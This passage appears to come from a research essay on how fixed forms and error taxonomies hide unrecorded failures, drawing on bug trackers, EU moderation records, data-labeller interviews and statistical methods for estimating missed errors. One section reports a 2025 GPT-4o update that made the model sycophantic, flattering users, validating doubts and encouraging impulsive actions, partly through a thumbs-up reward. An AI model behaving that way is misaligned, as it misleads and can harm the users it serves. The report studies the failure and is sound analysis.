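Some training methods already revise criteria as outputs change. Chen and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's current responses with those of a reference model and writes new criteria from the differences. The rubric can then cover new behaviour during training, but a language model still has to identify which differences matter.

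People also disagree about whether an output meets a criterion. Pan and colleagues used ratings in which four people compared the same replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. They predicted that a reply would win only when it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Predictions from a person's own criterion ratings contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Predictions from the average ratings of the other three people contradicted it in 28.8%. Even a complete list with a clear rule therefore won't reliably reproduce one person's judgment from other people's ratings.

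In the planted-error study, people assessed how serious the errors were but did not score answers with the rubric. A physician who noticed the 10 g dose might mark down a loosely related criterion, alert a supervisor, or follow the form literally and give full marks. In the translation experiments, some raters seem to have lowered the overall score for damage they did not mark. Raters cannot do this with a rubric that only adds up yes/no answers, but designers could allow it by asking for a separate overall score, and for a comment whenever that score differs sharply from the sum.

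## What records and interviews from working systems show

Companies and public bodies collect large numbers of records through forms with defaults and fixed categories. These records show how people fill in forms as part of their everyday work, which experiments can only imitate. But nobody assigned the forms at random, so people may choose a category often for reasons unrelated to the form.

### Severity levels in bug trackers

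Software developers record faults in systems called bug trackers. In Bugzilla, a widely used tracker, people who report a bug can usually set its severity, from "trivial" to "blocker", and the default is often "normal". Many reporters never change the default, according to *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), so many studies that train software to predict severity exclude "normal" reports. A report marked "normal" may describe a bug that someone judged to be ordinary or one whose severity nobody considered.

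People may leave a bug report's severity at the default to save effort, as laboratory experiments would suggest, or because the default is right. Eclipse, a large open-source project, describes "normal" as the default level and "typically the correct setting". If most bugs are ordinary, "normal" will be the most common level even when everyone chooses carefully.

Two projects used to give every new report an unsuitable default severity, "enhancement", which is a label for feature requests. At the D programming language, berni44 (2019), in *Default severity in Bugzilla should be normal*, complained that people often left the default unchanged, so bugs looked like feature requests and might be overlooked. At Wine, which lets people run Windows programs on other systems, the same default seemed to have the opposite effect. According to juan_lang, in *Deafult bug severity should be normal*, it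 invited people to pick a level that sounded very severe. Both accounts are impressions from people who handled the reports, without counts.

In 2009, the developer Kegel changed Wine's default bug severity to "normal". *Default bug severity should be normal* (Kegel, 2009) suggested judging the change by counting how often developers had to override the severity that users chose. Teams that review AI outputs could also count overrides, but the count would miss any record that nobody checks a second time.

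The clearest case comes from KDE, a project that makes desktop software, because its bug-report form changed overnight. KDE had decided that outsiders should no longer set a bug's importance, which includes its severity. Its crash-reporting tool had been marking its reports as crashes, but Bugzilla now ignored the mark and recorded them all as "normal", so a count of reports by severity would have shown crashes suddenly stopping. People who wanted a new feature could no longer say so in the severity field either, and started to write "[Wish]" in the title. Somebody then had to correct these reports by hand.

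Software that assigns severities can have a default too. In *Bug Classification in Quantum Software* (2025), a program rated every issue "Low" unless it found a reason to raise the level, and 93.7% of issues received that rating. Another rule moved closed issues back to "Low" unless they were critical, so the default may not account for the whole figure. According to Mozilla's *Defect Severity*, new Firefox bugs start with two dashes instead of a severity level. Nobody has to replace the dashes, but they distinguish bugs that nobody has rated from bugs rated "normal".

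It is hard to tell how many severity ratings are wrong. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* cites research by Tian and colleagues, who found inconsistent severities for about 51% of duplicate reports, which describe the same bug. Reporters could have used the default carelessly, but the same bug could also have ruined one person's work and only annoyed another.

More studies have checked whether reports are about bugs at all. According to *Bug or Not?* (2017), Herzig and colleagues (2013) read 7,401 reports and concluded that "every third bug is not a bug". Other estimates are far lower. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) estimates that 10–15% of the reports in its own data were misfiled, and cites an estimate for the MySQL database that works out at about 1%. It notes that reviewers differ on what counts as misfiled. None of these figures measure the effect of a default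 severity, because they concern only the type of report.

### Moderation decisions in the EU database

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores must explain every decision to remove or restrict something a user has posted, and send each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. At one count, the European Commission had received 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms in 180 days. All platforms use the same form, which the Commission's *API and Schema* sets out.

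| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ground for the decision | Required: illegal, or against the platform's terms and conditions |
| Category | Required: one from a list of 16, including "Violence", "Self-harm" and a catch-all |
| Additional category, detailed keywords | Optional |
| Type of content | Required: text, image, video and so on, or "other" with a description |
| Facts and circumstances | Required: up to 5,000 characters of free text |

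A platform can give a breach of its own terms as the ground in a statement and still choose "Self-harm" as the category. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that platforms gave a breach of their terms as the ground in 99.8% of them. Later writers have mistaken this figure for the share of statements in the catch-all category.

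The 0.2% figure may also understate how much of the content was illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content that breaks both the law and their own rules as a breach of their rules, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The form has an optional field for marking such content as illegal too. Of the eight large social media platforms in the study, only Snapchat used it systematically, in 28.9% of cases.

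Decisions are also spread unevenly across the categories. *EU Digital Services Act Lacks Transparency to Assess Its Impact* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, found that nearly 90% of decisions on one day in July 2024 were in overly broad categories such as "scope of platform service". A copy of the old list from the trading company eToro (2025) shows that this was the code for "Content in violation of the platform's terms and conditions". Nearly all decisions rested on those terms, so nearly all fitted this category.

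### What the revised template changed

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) announced new reporting rules that took effect on 1 July 2025. The rules gave platforms a standard template for their periodic transparency reports, which contain totals rather than individual decisions. The database now uses the same categories as these reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says this makes it easy to compare platforms on matters such as scams or the protection of minors.

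ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) recommended replacing "scope of platform service" with specific categories. The current list instead has another catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", though the word "other" suggests that platforms should try the specific categories first. The catch-all is still the most reported category, but its rank does not show whether its share has fallen.

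Trujillo and colleagues analysed 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, the first period under the new rules. Snapchat put 93% of its statements in the catch-all category. Pinterest gave "other" as the type of nearly all its content and described it as a "Pin", which can be an image or a video. Facebook and Instagram chose "other" as the content type in at least three quarters of their statements and described the content as accounts. This was accurate, because the form has no option for accounts.

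The labels for AI-generated content show how misleading such records can be. TikTok never chose "synthetic media" in 169 million statements, while X chose it in almost all of its 220,000. An analyst who relied on the labels alone would conclude that X restricts a lot of AI-generated content and TikTok restricts none.

Many decisions may never reach the database. The table compares two official records of the decisions that platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

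| Platform, second half of 2025 | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The platforms had noticed a violation, judged it and acted on it, but the record seems to have been lost at submission. Trujillo and colleagues warn that the gaps could also come from different ways of counting or of reading the rules, and that the data can't show which record is more accurate.

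### Why the catch-all category fills up

The usual explanation is that platforms choose the answer that takes the least effort and carries the least legal risk. Their free-text answers support this. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping entered the same standard text about the facts in 99.5% of its statements. To explain why content breached its terms, Facebook always cited "sections 3.2". Pinterest's answers to the same question distinguished adult content, hateful activities and medical misinformation, so the form did allow more detail. Requiring a comment evidently does not make it informative if the people writing it do not want to explain.

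The form may also be part of the problem. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the form's categories overlap. The keywords for the catch-all category include nudity, age restrictions and goods that sellers are not allowed to offer, although the protection of minors and prohibited products have separate categories. Other rules, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity, have no category.

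Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the database's categories. The model used the catch-all category more than any other, for 21.4% of its labels, even though it had no legal risk to avoid and no reports to file. This is weak evidence against the form because the labels seem unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled a sample of passages, only 12% of the model's catch-all labels matched theirs. The overlap in the published keywords is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it.

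Differences between services also matter. Wikipedia's terms matched only two of the 14 specific categories, and the model detected nothing about elections in adult sites' terms. Snapchat's 93% could partly be legal nudity, which the form lists under the catch-all category.

The pattern may also come from very few choices. Platforms can send statements automatically, up to 100 at a time, so a programmer may label millions of decisions by choosing once which category a company rule belongs to. In that case, the records are weak evidence of how individual moderators use a form. They may be better evidence of how model raters behave, since those also apply one set of instructions many times.

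The database does not hold the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so outsiders can't measure how many statements are in the wrong category. Herzig and colleagues, by contrast, could reread bug reports and reclassify them.

### AI incident reports

People who classify AI incidents often work from descriptions with little detail. Several groups have applied their own schemes to the press articles and other reports in the AI Incident Database. A scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University focuses on harm and separates actual harm from near misses. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and its technical failures. Because journalists rarely know the technical cause, this scheme has separate fields for known and potential failures, so raters can record a suspicion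 without presenting it as fact.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's editors reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies. They found that some incidents are inherently ambiguous, and that uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. If thousands of people share variants of one fake video, for example, editors could count one incident or thousands. An empty or doubtful field can therefore result from the taxonomy, the source article or the incident itself.

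Official forms can allow free description but limit which events are reported. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, provides for reports that give the date of a "critical safety incident", the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description in plain words, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The description is open-ended, but developers write it only after deciding that an event meets the legal definition. Most everyday chatbot failures don't meet that definition, just as near misses fall outside the EU's.

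### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

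By that account, the model did well in automated tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

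Feedback buttons contributed to the problem. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply but not why. A menu of complaints that appears after a thumbs-down would hardly help, since a user who enjoys being flattered would not give a thumbs-down.

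The episode fits the idea that developers overlook failures for which they have no category. The testers noticed something, but they had no measure for it, so developers had to weigh an impression against numbers. Some testers may have described sycophancy as a tone problem, as the raters did in the invented example at the start when they filed flattery under "wrong tone".

But a single case can't establish the general claim, and this one has other explanations. The testers' warning did reach the people who decided on the release, so the problem may have been how those people weighed it rather than how the testers recorded it. A sycophancy test might also have been too weak to detect the change. The episode is well known because the release went wrong. Testers may often feel that a model is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong, and such cases rarely become public. The account also comes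 from OpenAI itself, after widespread criticism.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try new models early and comment on them, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to stop a release, even without a precise measurement. The new tests cover only sycophancy, but the other changes could also help with a failure nobody has thought of yet, if managers are willing to delay a release because of an impression.

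### What data workers do when no label fits

Interviews can show what a rater thought before ticking a box, which records can't. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images. They argue that clients and managers impose their classifications on the workers, and through them on the data, and that most people involved come to see this as normal.

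Freelance workers describe similar pressure. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers shared their screens and explained their decisions while labelling tweets about women as hate speech or not. One found a tweet aggressive but not clearly hateful and would have liked a third option for borderline cases. The form had only two, so the worker chose "hate speech", and the recorded answer is identical to one from someone who had no doubts.

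Other workers resolved borderline cases differently. One preferred to call a tweet hateful if it might make someone uncomfortable. Another wanted to leave some leeway for remarks that offend by accident. The worker who had wanted a third option said that on some days, when annoyed at how sensitive everyone had become, they might choose "not hate speech" instead. A missing option of this kind can add errors in both directions, whereas a badly worded category may push most raters the same way.

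Most of the workers nevertheless put the instructions before their own judgment, mainly because of money. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject work and refuse to pay for it. One worker said clients are not looking for opinions and "want their data in those buckets". Another called being subjective "a big no-no", since some clients do not pay for it. A third did not always agree with a client's definition of hate speech but followed it anyway. Participants in drug trials had also told interviewers that they sometimes kept quiet because they feared the consequences.

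Some workers did not comply. One sometimes got into trouble for putting personal values first and thought it was worth it. An experienced worker felt secure enough to take an independent view and abandoned tasks that conflicted with it. If workers who object to a set of categories leave, those who remain will appear to agree with those categories more than workers in general do.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also had 109 other workers label tweets on two forms. The first offered only "hate speech" and "not hate speech". The second replaced "hate speech" with five types, including a catch-all category.

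| Share of tweets that workers labelled as hate speech | Two options | Five types, or not hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning workers | 28.9% | 45.4% |
| Right-leaning workers | 41.5% | 68.1% |

The increase resembles the result of the fault-tree experiments, in which people judged a problem more important when it took up more branches. But everyone used the longer form second, with different tweets and additional instructions and examples, so the number of options may not have caused the increase.

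The five types did not work well either. For tweets that experts had classified as threats or violent abuse, workers chose that type in only 9 of 38 answers. The experts had adapted the list for this purpose, yet they put 20 of the 50 hateful tweets in the residual category, more than in any other.

The interviews are good evidence that raters notice things they do not record, which label counts alone can't show. They don't show how often this happens, because nine people are too few and workers probably think harder than usual when explaining each decision to a researcher. They also provide no information about faults the workers missed.

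Sometimes workers give the missing information to the client directly. One worker, uncomfortable with the lack of guidance on the first form, said they would normally write to the client and ask for more. If the client answers, the instructions may improve, but the question never appears in the data.

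## Ways to estimate and find the failures left out

The interviews with data workers could not show how many failures go unrecorded. Biologists have a similar problem when counting animals that mostly stay hidden, and some of their methods also work for counting failures.

### Counting what two reviews missed

In *capture-recapture*, biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. With AI outputs, two reviewers check the same outputs without consulting each other. The first finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and m failures appear on both lists. If the reviews are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's failures as of all N failures:

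m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 30% of the failures on the first list, so the second list probably contains about 30% of all the failures, which makes the total about 100. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 are on neither list. Chapman's version of this estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of failures on both, corrects for small counts and gives 97.

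Two reviews are not independent if both reviewers use the same error taxonomy. Suppose the outputs contain 100 failures, but the taxonomy covers only 60 of them and the reviewers record only those. The first reviewer finds 40 and the second finds 30. The second reviewer has found half of the 60 listed failures, and so probably half of the first reviewer's 40.

| Invented numbers | Independent reviews | Reviews that share a taxonomy |
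|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds | 40 | 40 |
| Second reviewer finds | 30 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 42 | 10 |
| Actual number that both missed | 42 | 50 |

The estimate is right for the listed failures but leaves out all the others. In practice, raters record some unlisted failures, so the error would usually be smaller. But anything that makes the same failures hard for both reviewers to find lowers the estimate.

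Other problems push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes one search for citations by label and another for citations by name. An author needs only one of the two, so the searches found few of the same citations and the formula gave too high a total. Two raters with different error lists could also overlap too little for the same reason. False alarms inflate the estimate too, because a second reviewer is unlikely to report the same imaginary fault.

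### How well these estimates have worked

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimates are often too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes this to assumptions that real inspections do not fully meet, and reports that a correction based on past experience helped. In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Four separate reviews of every output would be expensive, so AI developers would probably have to limit the method to a small sample.

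Capture-recapture estimates can also be far too low or far too high, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* suggests this may discourage people from using the method. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on faults that arose naturally in a student project and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. They were still useful for deciding whether to inspect the document again, which requires less precision than an exact count.

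*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents, though to missing log entries rather than faults that reviewers missed. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the components that pass on log data. After 23 runs with technical problems were excluded, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277 runs. This result depended on a different kind of record, which showed the system's state at the end of each run. With only the two ordinary logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

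For AI evaluation, this suggests that a second review with the same form may add little, and that user complaints or an expert working without a form would make a better second source. Even then, the estimate may be wrong with no visible sign of it. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record could not capture. The interval was hardly wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

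Theodoro also cites a study that used capture-recapture with language models as judges to estimate how many labels in a dataset were wrong. The study's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

### Estimating kinds of failure nobody has seen

A related method, *Chao1*, estimates how many kinds of failure are missing from a sample. If f₁ kinds appeared exactly once and f₂ kinds exactly twice,

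number of unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

When many kinds of failure appear only once, it suggests that other, equally rare kinds did not appear at all. An estimate of how many are missing is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Suppose raters describe 200 failures of 25 kinds, with ten kinds seen once and five seen twice. The estimate is then 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 missing kinds, for a total of 35. The real number may be higher, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this formula to language models, describes the result as a minimum.

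It also points out that such estimates cover only what the same sampling process could eventually find. If raters can only tick boxes, an unlisted kind of failure can't be recorded, so it doesn't affect f₁. To use Chao1 on failures outside a taxonomy, developers need to let raters describe faults in their own words and have someone group the descriptions afterwards.

The *Good–Turing* method estimates how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. It divides f₁, the number of kinds seen only once, by the number of failures in the sample, here 10/200 or 5%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) reports that the estimate is right on average but varies widely between samples.

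*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for deciding when developers can stop testing. The researchers tried it on 5,001 real sessions of people using AI coding agents. A language model examined the 1,033 sessions with low success scores and described the failures it found, and the researchers clustered these descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. They then drew sessions at random to simulate a developer testing an agent before release.

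At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure, and this share fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this share was below 10%. Using a cheaper, imperfect labeller for most sessions cut the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Clustering real usage can thus reveal hundreds of kinds of failure that nobody listed in advance, but after thousands of sessions, almost one in ten may still show a new one.

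These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the failures. Li and colleagues note that a very coarse taxonomy can let testing stop sooner. A developer who labels every failure a "factual error", for example, will soon stop finding new types. The researchers also treated every session with a high success score as free of failures, so they did not count faults that left the score high. The method does not measure severity either, so the next new failure could be trivial or disastrous.

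### Asking before showing the list

To find out which failures are missing as well as how many, a developer can have raters do an *open pass*, writing down whatever seems wrong before they see the error list. Similar steps tended to bring out the more troublesome side effects in drug trials, improve managers' fault-tree estimates and reduce missed cancers in mammogram searches.

An open pass makes each task longer, and someone has to read the comments. A developer could limit the extra work by requiring an open pass for only a random tenth of the outputs, as long as raters don't know in advance which ones.

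It takes less work to ask raters for a description whenever they choose "other", and to turn recurring descriptions into new categories. This reveals only faults that raters bother to describe, and it helps only if someone reads the descriptions and recodes the old records.

Language models can do some of this reading, but researchers need to check their work on real data. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for six themes in more than 3,000 emails about open-source software projects. Its F1 scores in tests were 0.74 to 1.00, but when a researcher checked 60 of its positive labels for each theme, 8% to 54% were wrong, depending on the theme. Having the model review its own positive labels raised F1 scores by 0.04 to 0.25. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a model that does well in tests may still make errors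 on the full data that the tests didn't reveal.

User reports can also reveal failures missing from the taxonomy, because people can describe in their own words what went wrong in real use. But users can't report an error they don't recognise, and they seldom complain about flattery.

### Reviewers who have not seen the rubric

Someone who knows the rubric may look only for what it contains, so Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, used reviewers who had not seen it, although all of them were language models. Their system drafts a rubric and tests it with two model-written answers. One is deliberately poor, with faults the rubric may not cover, and the other meets every criterion. For each answer, a reviewer sees only the task and the answer and lists what is wrong or missing. Another model call turns relevant complaints that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.

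Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics by ranking answers from eight models, once with those rubrics and once with expert-written ones. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings across four sets of tasks.

| Stage | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two tests | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After the poor answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
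| After the answers that met every criterion | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round raised the correlation slightly, to 0.428. More criteria alone don't explain the improvement, since combining all five of the system's first drafts gave 103 criteria per rubric but a correlation of only 0.402.

Expert rubrics are an imperfect standard because experts also leave things out, as the planted errors in medical answers showed. A new criterion that catches something the experts overlooked earns no credit in this comparison. The same model wrote the rubrics and did the reviewing, so its blind spots probably remained. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every generated rubric. Human reviewers who have not seen the rubric would cost more but might notice different faults.

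### Building the list from the errors

Developers can also build a list of error categories from the errors themselves instead of repairing an existing list. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents ErrorMap, a method that does this with a language model. The model compares each wrong answer with the reference solution or with other models' correct answers, identifies the first major error and describes it in a short phrase. It then groups the phrases into categories and assigns each error to one of them.

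Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. The most common are "missing required element" (15.6% of errors) and misinterpreting the task (11.5%), while factual errors make up only 5.7%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues remark that earlier taxonomies hardly mention missing elements, so building categories from the errors seems to have uncovered a common failure that fixed lists mostly left out.

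The categories reportedly cover 95.2% of the errors, but they were built from essentially the same errors, which makes high coverage easier to achieve. The figure doesn't show how well the categories would cover the failures of future models. The method also records only one error per answer, so it misses any second fault. It examines only answers that a benchmark scored as failures, so it would miss a correct answer that flatters the user.

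Another model may also produce a different list of categories. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the process, they recovered 88% of the original categories with a larger sample and a reworded prompt, but 52% with a smaller model and half the original sample.

### Measuring the quality of a taxonomy

Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, proposed four measures for comparing taxonomies:

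- *Coverage* is the share of errors that fit a named category instead of "other".
- *Exclusivity* is high if a language model rarely feels confident about more than one category for the same error.
- *Balance* is high if errors are spread evenly across the categories. With m categories and a share pᵢ of errors in category i, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m.
- *Usability* combines how accurately language models apply the categories with how well human raters agree.

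One study tested taxonomies by Politzer and Ramirez (1973), Tucker and colleagues (1974), Bryant and colleagues (2017) and Fei and colleagues (2023) on 487 errors in English learners' writing. Its scores for exclusivity and model accuracy are averages over four language models.

| Taxonomy | Coverage | Exclusivity | Balance | Model accuracy (micro F1) | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
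| Politzer and Ramirez | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Tucker and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Bryant and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Fei and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Someone using the list by Tucker and colleagues would put 84% of the errors under "other". The list by Bryant and colleagues did best on coverage and human agreement, but it may have had an advantage because the tool that marked the dataset's errors was built around that list.

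None of the measures is enough by itself. A list with a single category called "error" would have perfect coverage, but developers would learn nothing from it. Exclusivity depends on the model as much as on the list, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.77 for the taxonomy by Tucker and colleagues. An even spread isn't always desirable, because some failures are much more common than others.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) does not report coverage because some items in its software data were irrelevant and belonged under "other". A more basic problem is that coverage can be calculated only for errors that someone has already found. A developer should therefore calculate it from an open review, not from records that raters made with the taxonomy itself.

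### What openness costs

Free descriptions take a lot of work to sort. Nakashima and colleagues cite a team that spent 328 person-hours, or almost half an hour per item, building two taxonomies from 687 items. Automated methods took minutes to hours, although one tended to produce overly complicated taxonomies.

Detailed categories can also reduce agreement. When Nakashima and colleagues had several language models apply the generated taxonomies, the models tended to agree less at the more detailed levels. Developers can report only the broad categories when they need reliable counts and use the detailed ones to look for new problems.

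Changing a taxonomy also makes trends harder to interpret. In the invented example at the start, the same outputs produced 60 records of false statements under one taxonomy and 48 under the other. A developer who switched from the first to the second would seem to have cut false statements by a fifth. If raters label a sample of old outputs with the new taxonomy, the developer can estimate how much of the change comes from the categories.

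Taxonomies built from errors tend to become fixed lists because of this need for comparable figures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues released ErrorAtlas as a static taxonomy to make comparisons easier, though they plan to update it. Dunivin and colleagues read the model's labels without preset error categories, found two common types of mistake, and then told the model to check for those two. The model would probably overlook a third type. Reviewing a small random sample without the list after every major change to a model would show when the list has become outdated.

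### A direct test

A randomized experiment could measure how much an error list helps and how much it narrows attention. Researchers would plant eight kinds of error in a set of AI outputs and write two lists, each naming four of those kinds. They would randomly assign raters from one pool to four forms.

| Form | What raters see |
|---|---|
| Blank | A comment box only |
| List A | Error kinds 1–4 and "other" with a comment box |
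| List B | Error kinds 5–8 and "other" with a comment box |
| Open pass first | A comment box, then one of the two lists |

Each kind of error would appear on some raters' forms but not on others', so differences in difficulty between kinds of error would not distort the comparison. People who don't know which form a rater used would decide whether each record describes a planted error.

Suppose raters with the blank form record 40% of the planted errors, while raters with a list record 60% of the listed errors and 30% of the unlisted ones. The list adds 20 percentage points for the errors it names and costs 10 points for the others. If it covers a share c of real failures, raters with the list record more failures overall when

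0.6c + 0.3(1 − c) > 0.4

which is true if c is above one third. Even then, the list would make unlisted failures harder to discover.

The experiment would need roughly 350 judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30%, and more if each rater contributes several judgments. It should include outputs without planted errors to measure false alarms. Afterwards, raters could review the faulty passages, mixed with sound ones, and say which problems they had noticed. This would help separate failures they overlooked from failures they saw but did not record.

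Language models could take the same test, but as a separate group. The number of errors per output should be small and equal across forms, because models may find a smaller share of the errors when an output contains more of them. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of planted security flaws in C programs with one flaw per file, but 46% with nine.
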